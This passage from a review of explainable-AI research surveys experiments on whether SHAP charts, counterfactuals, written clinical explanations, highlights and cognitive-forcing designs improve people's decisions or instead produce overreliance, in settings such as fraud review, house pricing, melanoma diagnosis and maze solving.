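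Developers choose features that make a model accurate, and these may differ greatly from what a professional thinks about. One model used summaries, such as the number of failed requests and the randomness of the web addresses, to detect computers infected with malware. Security analysts found the original logs more useful because they needed to investigate the particular addresses. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery had trouble with features that summarised a signal over time, and found the signal itself easier to interpret. Course instructors, by contrast, preferred a broad idea such as "participation" to separate counts of posts and completed assignments.

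There is therefore no single level of detail that makes features interpretable. Zytek and colleagues suggest converting features back into a form that suits the user, for example by undoing the rescaling a model required or marking values that software filled in. Researchers have given little attention to what the right form is. Of 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, 49 claimed to produce them, but only 18 of those gave a concrete definition.

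Merging features is hard because the contribution of a merged feature doesn't always equal the sum of the separate contributions. In the example with a copy of B, adding the contributions of B and its copy gives 0.117, but treating them as one feature from the start gives 0.15. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that contributions should be assigned to groups of features from the start. It proves that ordinary contributions can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and gives a more positive result for groups.

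Unfamiliar features probably explain some of the trouble people have with explanations at work, but not the results with lay participants. Those participants understood bathrooms, marriage and university degrees, yet explanations in those terms didn't improve their decisions about apartments or incomes. Zytek and colleagues also report what confused people, but not whether clearer features improved their decisions.

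### Unasked questions and unsuitable formats

Tim Miller surveyed research on how people explain things to one another in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019). One of his main findings, as quoted by Kumar and colleagues, is that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. He and his co-authors observe in *Explainable AI* (2017) that such contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the answer needs to cover only the difference between the two cases. People also mention only one or two causes, according to the summary of Miller's survey in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020).

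SHAP explains why an output differs from the average output. This is a contrastive question, but hardly anyone asks it. In the bank example, the average is 0.6, an output no applicant ever gets. The fraud analyst is more likely to wonder why this payment scored 0.40 when the same customer's payment last week scored 0.10.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate selectiveness with an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People asked to explain the long wings prefer to mention the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation, which is not. This preference conflicts only partly with dividing the credit among all the causes, although Kumar and colleagues consider the two fundamentally at odds. When a beetle with all three causes is compared with one that has none, Shapley's rule gives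 ⅔ of the credit to temperature and ⅙ to each mutation, so temperature still gets the most. If the beetle has only one of the mutations, the rule gives ½ to temperature and ½ to that mutation, which doesn't reflect the distinction people make.

Explaining things in a way people find natural doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Miller's findings concern what people say and prefer. Counterfactual explanations are contrastive, but they did no better than feature contributions in Haag's pooled results.

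Cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, concerns how the format of information affects performance on a task. As *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022) summarises it, a person has to turn information into a mental picture of the problem. This takes little effort and performance improves if the format suits the task, but otherwise the person has to translate the information, which takes effort and makes performance worse. The early work compared spatial tasks with symbolic ones.

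Signed contributions suit someone working out a model's output, but not the analyst, who can already see the output and has to decide whether to trust it. Cognitive fit could therefore explain why people do well on proxy tasks with explanations that don't improve their decisions.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that saliency maps helped people in two of three situations. They seemed to fail when the important regions looked alike across categories, as when telling cat and dog breeds apart by their ears. The maps showed where to look but not what to look for, and more faithful maps were no more useful.

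Other evidence is mixed. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that some earlier studies found weighted factors more helpful and others found rules more helpful, which is what the theory would predict if the studies used different tasks. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) randomly assigned people to charts, rules or ordinary language and, as its title indicates, counts against a strong effect of format. But it doesn't directly test fit, which would require comparing the same formats on tasks that should favour different ones.

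### Which reasons predict ignoring and which predict overreliance

These arguments lead to different expectations about behaviour, and each could turn out to be wrong:

| Proposed reason | What users would tend to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The list doesn't show what would change the prediction | Misread contributions as the effects of changes, or ignore them after being misled | People predict the effects of changes as well from contributions as from seeing those effects |
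| The list describes the model, not the world | Overrely on a model whose reasons match their beliefs about causes | Contributions don't affect people's beliefs about causes |
| The list adds no information | Ignore it once they know the case well | Experts with all the data and plenty of time benefit as much as hurried users |
| Nobody can check the answer from the list | Overrely on wrong predictions with plausible reasons | Lists that don't make checking easier still help people catch errors |
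| The features are unfamiliar | Ignore the list, or reject good predictions along with it | Clearer features don't change how people use the list |
| The list answers a question nobody asked | Ignore it | People make no more use of answers to their own questions |
| The format doesn't suit the task | Ignore it to save effort | The same format works best on very different tasks |

The mathematical objections probably explain little of what happened in online experiments, because people have to study the contributions before they can misunderstand them, and many participants spent less than five seconds on an explanation. The arguments about effort and missing information fit that behaviour better. The mathematical objections matter more for people who read the numbers closely, such as a cardiologist adjusting a dose or an auditor checking for discrimination.

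The difficulty of checking is the best candidate explanation for overreliance. The radiologists followed both right and wrong advice more often with heatmaps. Kumar and colleagues also cite a field study of a company whose managers declared a model useful once its most important features matched their intuitions. Such a match is easy to find but is weak evidence that a particular prediction is right.

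Ignoring and overreliance can also occur together, because someone who skips the list may still be reassured that the model has reasons. Researchers could separate the two using models like those with duplicate databases, by showing people identical scores with one of two correct but different lists and showing another group only the score. If the two lists led to the same decisions as the score alone, people would probably be ignoring them. If both lists increased agreement with the model by the same amount, having a list would be reassuring people regardless of its contents. If decisions differed between the lists, people would be using the contents, though the difference they responded to would have nothing to do with the payment.

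## Experiments with other kinds and wordings of explanation

Some objections to feature contributions have obvious remedies. Software can show what would change a prediction, or explain the prediction in sentences instead of a chart. Designers can also leave out the model's reasons and show people something else that helps with the decision. Pooled results show no clear advantage for any one type of explanation, but an average can hide a design that works well for a particular task, so the individual experiments are worth examining.

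### Counterfactual explanations with ranges

A counterfactual explanation usually describes one altered case. Suppose a model prices a house at €350,000. SHAP might attribute +€40,000 to the living area. A counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted €300,000 if the house had 104 square metres of living area and 35 square metres of garden. Unlike the contributions, this shows how different features would change the prediction, but only for one imaginary house. The reader can't tell whether 100 square metres of living area and 45 of garden would have had the same effect. An interval counterfactual gives ranges, such as 98 to 110 square metres of living area and 20 to 50 of garden, and any house within them would get a prediction of €300,000 or less.

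Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared both kinds of counterfactual with SHAP and with the prediction alone. In early 2025 they recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each person one of the four displays. The houses came from a synthetic dataset modelled on the Dutch market, and each had ten features. Participants went through three stages:

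| Stage | What participants saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | Features, prediction and any explanation | Estimated the true price |
| 20 houses | Features only | Estimated the true price and the model's prediction |
| 30 houses | Features only, with three hidden for half of the houses | Chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model |

Participants got outcome feedback in the first two stages but not in the third. A higher score in the third stage raised their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

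In the first stage, people with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people with the prediction alone, by about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale. The differences for ordinary counterfactuals (0.12) and SHAP (0.10) were not statistically significant. The three estimates are close together, and no type of explanation differed significantly from another, so the results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other types.

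The larger effect came in the third stage, where houses were shown with all their features. People who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than the prediction-only group, but people who had seen SHAP or ordinary counterfactuals did not. The published coefficient implies that seeing intervals multiplied a person's odds of choosing the model by about 54, which would turn a 50% chance into 98%. A figure this extreme probably means that some participants nearly always chose the model and others almost never did. In that case, the average difference between the groups would be much smaller than the coefficient suggests.

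It is harder to say whether the extra reliance was warranted. In every group, errors tended to be larger on houses people priced themselves than on houses they left to the model. Relying more on the model therefore probably helped, whether or not people had learned which houses to price themselves. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the trust was justified.

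In the second stage, people who had seen intervals were no better than anyone else at anticipating the model's predictions or at pricing houses without its help. They seem to have trusted the model more without understanding it measurably better. When the researchers hid three features, all four groups chose the model more than half the time, and the effect of intervals disappeared. People apparently didn't need an explanation to see that delegating made sense when they lacked information.

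The target price used for the counterfactuals could also have affected the first stage. Röber and colleagues describe it in two ways, as 50,000 below the true price and as 50,000 below the model's prediction. If they used the true price, the explanations gave participants a clue to it, because reaching the target would take bigger changes to a house the model had priced too high than to one it had priced too low. Participants may not have noticed, since they got through 70 houses in about 25 minutes.

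### Counterfactuals for yes-or-no decisions

A decision with two outcomes has a natural threshold, and a counterfactual shows how far the case is from it. A house price has no such threshold, so someone pricing a house has little reason to ask what would lower the prediction by €50,000.

In 2023 Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne compared counterfactual statements with causal ones in four experiments with 731 people. One topic was drinking and driving. A causal statement might be that an app judged a driver to be over the limit because she had drunk a lot, which is close to putting a single large feature contribution into words. The counterfactual version would be that the app would have judged her to be under the limit if she had drunk less. People rated counterfactuals as more helpful, but predicted the AI's decisions no better with them than with causal statements. Counterfactuals did improve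 accuracy more when people made their own decisions.

This is the opposite of the usual result, in which an explanation helps people guess a model's output but doesn't help them make decisions. However, comparing two kinds of explanation can't show whether either works better than showing the prediction alone.

In an online experiment reported in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided whether to approve eight loan requests. The researchers compared working without AI, seeing a prediction alone, and seeing a prediction with one of four styles of explanation: similar cases, feature contributions, rules or counterfactuals. Each prediction came with the AI's confidence in it and the AI's general accuracy.

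People were no more accurate with feature-based explanations than with the other kinds of AI help. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but when the AI was right, counterfactuals made them more likely to follow it and reduced their mental effort. Judging the explanations only by how clear participants found them would have meant rejecting counterfactuals, the most promising style.

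Cau and Spano claim in their abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but in their introduction they write only that counterfactuals potentially did so. More agreement with correct advice would raise accuracy unless people also accepted more wrong advice. Each person made only eight decisions, so each decision changed their score by 12.5 percentage points, and small differences between styles would be hard to detect. A high confidence figure also made people more likely to follow the AI and reduced their mental effort. Showing the model's confidence could therefore be a simpler way to provide some of the same benefit.

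People who scored high on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were not significantly more accurate than people who scored low. The researchers had also expected this trait to affect the results, because if people ignore explanations to save effort, those who enjoy effort should use them better. Both groups ranked the explanations as less important to their decisions than the facts about the loan, but more important than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

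The loan results are more favourable to counterfactuals than the house-price results, perhaps because a counterfactual can show that a loan is close to the threshold. The house-price counterfactuals always showed what would lower the price by €50,000, so they could not show whether a case was borderline. Nobody has tested this idea by giving the same people both kinds of task.

### Words in place of charts

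Many people struggle to read charts of feature contributions, and sentences might be easier to understand. Family doctors in the UK can use an algorithm called QCancer to estimate a patient's risk of cancer from facts such as age and symptoms. In an earlier experiment, Pálfi and colleagues found that adding a contribution chart did not increase the doctors' trust in the algorithm or how far they took its advice. They suspected the doctors had found the chart hard to understand. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by changing both how the contributions were calculated and how they were presented.

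They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one feature at a time to a baseline value and reports how much the prediction changes. The baseline here was a healthy 40-year-old. One fictitious patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, and QCancer put her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Occlusion-1 gave these contributions, in percentage points:

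| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age of 65 | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index | −2.2 |

The numbers add up to 108, although the patient's predicted risk is only 31.9%. The features reinforce one another, so removing any of the main ones removes much of the risk. SHAP divides this shared effect among the features so that the contributions add up to the right total. Occlusion-1 doesn't divide it, and each of its numbers is the amount the predicted risk would fall without that feature. Without the difficulty swallowing, the risk would be 31.9 − 30.8, or about 1%. For the fraud analyst, the equivalent number would show how far the score would fall if the card country matched.

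Rago and colleagues showed SHAP only as a chart, but Occlusion-1 either as a chart or as sentences such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". Participants rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Explanation | Lay people (94) | Medical students (69) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

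Among lay people, the format mattered more than the method. They rated the text significantly higher than either chart, and the two charts about the same. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor. The medical students' ratings fit this conclusion less well. They rated the Occlusion-1 chart as highly as the text and trusted it significantly more than the SHAP chart, which suggests that the method mattered to them. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of format and method because it had no text version of SHAP. The researchers couldn't see how to express a Shapley value in a sentence that was both faithful and easy to follow, which is a reason against using SHAP with the public.

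The improvement was also only in how well people thought they understood. Rago and colleagues asked them to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The published odds imply that a typical lay participant had about a 32% chance of choosing correctly for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. For a typical medical student, the figures were 24% and 39%. Only the 39% was reliably better than guessing, and the difference between the methods was not significant in either group.

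Yet 72% of the lay people and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature in at least three of four explanations. They could pick out the largest number without knowing what it measured. That may sometimes be enough for a doctor deciding what to ask next. But the experiment can't show whether any of the formats would improve on the risk figure alone, because the researchers showed every participant an explanation and didn't ask anyone to decide whether to refer a patient.

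### A clinical interpretation alongside SHAP

Sentences can also include medical reasoning that a list of contributions lacks. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each written case, saw a recommendation from a decision support system, and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Every clinician used all three versions, and the researchers varied the order.

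| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Average usability score (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

These clinicians did not ignore the explanations. On these averages, a clinician who planned to order two units of blood and then saw a recommendation of four would end up at 3.0 units with the result only, 3.2 with SHAP added, and about 3.5 with both SHAP and the clinical interpretation.

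This shows that the clinicians accepted more of the advice, not that they made better decisions. The clinical interpretation brought the order closest to the right amount if the patient needed four units but did the most harm if the patient needed two, and the weight of advice is 0.73 in both cases. Clinicians who trusted the system more, were more satisfied with it and found it more usable tended to accept more of its advice.

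The clinical interpretation persuaded experienced clinicians too. When they saw only the result, faculty members moved about a third of the way towards the recommendation (0.34), less than residents did (0.51). With the clinical interpretation, both groups moved 0.73 of the way. The specialties may have differed more. The weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83 among emergency staff, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 in surgical departments, a change that could easily be due to chance. These subgroups were small, so the difference between them needs confirmation.

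The usability scores also reflect how much clinicians liked the system, and much of the increase came from this rather than from greater ease of use. With the added explanations, clinicians were keener to use the system often (up from 2.97 to 4.08 on a five-point scale) and felt more confident using it. But they rated it as no less complex and as requiring just as much learning beforehand.

A clinical interpretation meets users' wish for familiar terms and reference points, such as the normal ranges that one participant in Haas and colleagues' study requested. No version offered the interpretation without the SHAP chart, so the chart may have contributed little once clinicians had a medical reason. The interpretation could have influenced them by reminding them of relevant medicine, which would be a benefit, or just by sounding authoritative.

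### Highlights designed for document matching

All of these explanations describe the model's prediction. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would do better with help on the decision itself. Their motivating example was editors choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Software scores how well each candidate's publications match a paper, but the editor still has to search those publications for the right expertise. In a survey of people who had done this job for language-technology conferences, 20% called the scores "not very useful or not useful at all".

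Editors are hard to recruit in large numbers, so the researchers used a simpler matching task. They showed 271 people on Prolific a short summary and three news articles, each with a score for its similarity to the summary. Participants had three minutes to identify the article the summary described. Four of the 16 questions were easy, and on these the article with the highest score was always correct. On the 12 hard questions, the articles covered the same topic and differed only in details, and the highest score was correct a third of the time, no better than guessing.

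A control group saw only the articles and scores. The other participants also saw one of four kinds of highlighting:

- SHAP coloured the words that raised or lowered an article's similarity score.
- A summarising program highlighted the three sentences that best captured the article.
- Two methods designed for the task looked for the sentences in each article that best matched each sentence of the summary. They gave matching sentences the same colour and used the darkest shade for identical phrases. One compared wording and the other compared meaning.

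| Highlighting | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP | 35.2% |
| Summarising program | 36.7% |
| Task-specific, by meaning | 58.6% |

Both task-specific methods significantly improved accuracy on the hard questions, while SHAP and the summarising program significantly reduced it. The researchers had registered these four comparisons before collecting the data, which makes the results more convincing. People with the meaning-based highlights took 33 seconds per hard question, about a fifth less than the control group's 42. The SHAP group was also faster than the control group, but barely more accurate than someone picking articles at random. On easy questions, none of the highlights made a noticeable difference.

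One set of three articles, all about the eruption of the Calbuco volcano in Chile, shows what went wrong. All three mentioned the red alert and the evacuations, but only the correct one mentioned that volcanic flows had raised the river levels. SHAP didn't visibly highlight that sentence, because a detail that settles the question for a reader may hardly affect a general measure of similarity. Participants who read mainly the coloured words could easily have missed it. The task-specific methods highlighted it because the summary contained a sentence about rivers. They led people to a fact they could check, much as the Siemens heatmaps did with missing components.

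Most people in every highlighting group still considered their highlights helpful, including those whose accuracy had suffered. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice*, describe this as increased confidence, but Kim and colleagues asked whether the highlights had helped, not how sure people were of their answers. The SHAP group was the most likely to say there were too many highlights, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a tidier display might have done less damage.

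The task's design favored the successful methods. The researchers had added a distinguishing detail to the summary by hand so that only one article was correct, and a method that checks the summary sentence by sentence is ideally suited to finding such a detail. Choosing a reviewer is less clear-cut, because several candidates may be suitable and no single sentence proves that one is. The hard questions were also unfair to SHAP, because an explanation of a score that is no better than chance can convey little of value, except perhaps a warning to ignore the score.

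Chen and Talwalkar conclude that designers should start from what the decision requires, even if the result no longer explains the model. For the fraud analyst, this might mean placing the delivery address next to the cardholder's address and marking the difference, or listing the customer's earlier payments from the same country. Either could help her decide whether the payment is genuine, though neither would show how the model arrived at 0.40. The merchant's experiments did not test such a display, so it is not known whether it would reduce costly mistakes.

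Testing many designs on busy professionals would be expensive, so Chen and Talwalkar suggest first screening the designs with a simulated user, a second model trained to find the right answer from whatever the screen would show. If the model does no better when the explanation is included, the explanation probably contains little that a person could use. They report that the results from a simulated user for the fraud task agreed with the disappointing results from the real analysts. This is a sensible way to discard designs but not to choose one, because a simulated user processes every highlight, even on a cluttered screen, and doesn't get distracted or reassured as a person might.

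### Explained skin diagnoses for physicians and lay people

Language models have made it easy to produce a fluent written reason for almost any prediction. Earlier systems for diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, explained their diagnoses to specialists in words and by highlighting regions of the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that these explanations made dermatologists more confident in their own diagnoses and more trusting of the system than an AI without explanations did. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), also reports a gain in accuracy. But dermatologists are well placed to check such reasons against the image.

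Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested people with less expertise. They posted the paper in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. In their first experiment, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and judged whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI was right about ten of the 12. The prediction-only group saw its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Here is how much each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

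| What lay people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The written explanation had the largest effect in both cases, and when the AI was wrong, it did more harm than the prediction alone by a statistically significant margin. The overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant.

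Whether such an explanation is worth having depends on the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of images on which the AI is right, the explanation's average effect is

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

With p at 10/12, this is a gain of about 2.9 points. The gain falls to zero when p is about 0.58. The calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to a worse AI and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The second assumption is doubtful here, because missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking a mole for one. The published figures imply that, across all the displays, AI help raised accuracy by about 11 points on moles but only about one point on melanomas.

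How the researchers produced the paragraphs helps to explain the results. GPT-4V wrote reasons for a prediction already made by a separate image classifier. When the classifier misclassified an irregular mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mismatch between its two halves, which is a recognised warning sign. It rarely invented features, but it applied the criteria to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. Lay people cannot tell how much irregularity should cause concern. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and lay people's preference for the written ones was more noticeable when the ratings were low. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and that newer models could have different effects.

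In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each of 12 photographs. They could list up to three possibilities. The AI was right on about 80% of the cases. The physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. The gain was 25.8 points for physicians who saw only the prediction and 17.7 for those who also saw a written explanation. That difference was not statistically significant, according to *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making* (Digital Health Insights, 2026), but there was no sign that the explanation helped.

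Physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues call this resilience, and MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says clinicians were not "tripped up" by bad advice. The evidence for this is weak, because people who are right only about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A physician who switches from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has been misled, but she scores zero both times. To measure resilience, the researchers would need to count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong answer.

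They did compare the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task, and the students were more deferential. They counted a person as deferential if that person was right only on cases where the AI was right. This measure has a similar problem, because someone who ignores the AI but can't diagnose the two or three cases it gets wrong also counts as deferential. The comparison suggests that training helps people work with the AI, but it doesn't show whether training makes them better at spotting bad advice or just better at diagnosis.

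The physicians also made surprisingly little use of good advice. With the AI's help, their first answer was right about 33% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI. Even counting all three of their answers, they reached only about 60%. They missed far more correct diagnoses through underreliance than they could have through overreliance, and the written explanations did not measurably reduce underreliance.

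The explanations may have helped physicians to judge their own answers. Among those who saw the written version, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 among physicians working without AI. A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong could send those patients to a dermatologist. But the comparison group had no AI at all, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction and the confidence figure beside it.

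## Experiments with other ways of using an explanation

Because a better explanation can't help people who don't read it, some researchers have changed when people see the explanation, what they gain from checking it, and whether they find out the right answer. Others have removed the model's recommendation and shown people only the evidence.

### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or a deliberate pause to interrupt a quick first judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to advice from an AI. They showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

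A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for how much each would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so people could notice the omission by comparing the list with the photograph.

Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of them added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs were:

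- **On demand.** Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- **Update.** Participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** Participants waited 30 seconds for the advice.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
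| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people still did far worse than people without the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. With forcing, people seem to have followed less of the AI's good advice as well as less of its bad advice.

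Every group that saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether forcing made people use the explanation or just made them look more carefully at the photograph. A pause before a prediction without an explanation might have worked equally well.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people above the median on this trait, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more clearly on the complete answer, which also required the best replacement. The share who gave it rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to about 6% in the second, though the second group's rise could be due to chance.

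Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult. They trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it often, but neither difference was significant. The drop in trust came from people who enjoyed thinking, whose ratings fell from 3.89 to 3.56. People also tended to catch more of the AI's errors with designs they trusted less. Their lower trust is partly justified, because noticing mistakes is a good reason to trust a system less.

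Most experiments on reliance already have people answer before seeing the advice, so their results may understate overreliance in workplaces like the merchant's, where analysts see the score immediately.

A more recent variation leaves part of the thinking to the user. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) gave people partial explanations while they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. These reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, but the results varied with task difficulty and users' need for cognition.

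Telling people to be critical doesn't seem to work, though it would be much easier. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* describes an experiment in which people sorted geometric shapes or judged whether images were real, with advice from an AI that made mistakes. Telling them to question every suggestion did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. A general warning doesn't help people find the suggestions they should doubt.

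### Making checking cheaper

People may also ignore an explanation because using it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 Prolific users. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would discover the mistake.

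On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids, people shown the path followed wrong answers less often than people shown only the answer. If the published effect is in log-odds, as it appears to be, it would reduce a 50% chance of following a wrong answer to about 15%. People shown the path were also more accurate on these mazes, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

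The same path was much less useful when it was written out. People who got directions such as "left, left, up, right" followed wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. That result covers only about 45 decisions, but it shows that people will reject an AI's answer when the error is obvious.

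In the final study, the researchers also measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or with the path as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. Participants seem to have had a reasonable sense of when an explanation would save them work.

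This reasoning can be written as a rule. Ignoring false alarms, a check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the intended decision is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss from the error, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose the fraud analyst is inclined to approve a $50 payment with a 15% risk of fraud, which is average for the payments she reviews. A missed fraud would cost three times the payment, or $150. Checking the customer's history would take ten minutes, cost $10 of her time, and reveal 80% of frauds. The check would save 0.15 × 0.8 × $150 = $18 on average, so it is worth doing. For a $20 payment with the same risk, it would save only $7.20, which is less than the $10 it costs.

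If a display cut the check to two minutes without making it less reliable, the check would cost $2 and be worth doing for both payments. If she can read a list of contributions in ten seconds, reading it costs about 17 cents. But if reading it would reveal only 1% of frauds, it would save 9 cents on the $20 payment, and she would be right to skip it even though it is quick to read.

The merchant bears most of the loss while the analyst does the checking, so she may check less than the merchant would like. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and people followed the AI's wrong answers less often at the higher rate. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so finding the right exit instead of simply following the AI was worth an average of about a quarter of a cent per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high one. At the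 study's basic rate of pay, the smaller gain would justify less than a second of checking and the larger about 38 seconds. Participants in other online experiments may likewise have skipped explanations because they had little to gain from reading them.

The maze results may not apply to many real explanations. In the maze task, a path that crosses a wall proves that the answer is wrong, and Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability favours this kind of explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't necessarily tell from SHAP whether a prediction is right.

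They had also tried an earlier version of the idea on questions about Wikipedia articles, with the AI's answer highlighted in either one paragraph or five. They stopped those experiments early because they saw no sign of a large effect. They later concluded that even five paragraphs had been too easy, since many participants reported skimming for key words. That is plausible, but a theory about difficulty is hard to test if researchers decide only afterwards which tasks were difficult. A stronger test would measure how long it takes to solve the task and to check the explanation before anyone saw the AI's advice.

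### Eye movements during chest X-ray checks

Professionals can seldom prove an answer wrong as easily as people can in a maze, but an explanation might still prompt them to look at the evidence again. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined this with 56 medical students and doctors in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers gave them advice presented as an AI's, which was right for 18 of the X-rays.

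Half the participants could open an "evidence card" that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. It had no heatmap or confidence figure. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often people looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray. When the advice was wrong, the results were:

| | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
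| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Accepted the advice without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Correctly rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The differences in switching and viewing time were statistically significant. The published rates of switching imply that people took only about a second longer per X-ray. The card made them look for longer, but the share of their time that they spent on the X-ray didn't change.

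The improvement in decisions is much less certain. The group with the card made roughly nine more correct rejections than the other group, out of 168 in each. That difference could easily be chance, and Han and colleagues don't claim that the card improved diagnosis. They also point out that looking back and forth may reflect uncertainty. This may matter because the group with the card included slightly more students (15 of 28, compared with 11 of 28), who might look back and forth more even without the card.

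The card also contained little that depended on how a model worked. Any textbook could supply the signs of pleural effusion, and a checklist that was the same for every X-ray might have had the same effect. That would be good for hospitals, since a checklist doesn't require an explainable model. To find out, researchers would need to compare the card with such a checklist.

### Learning from outcomes

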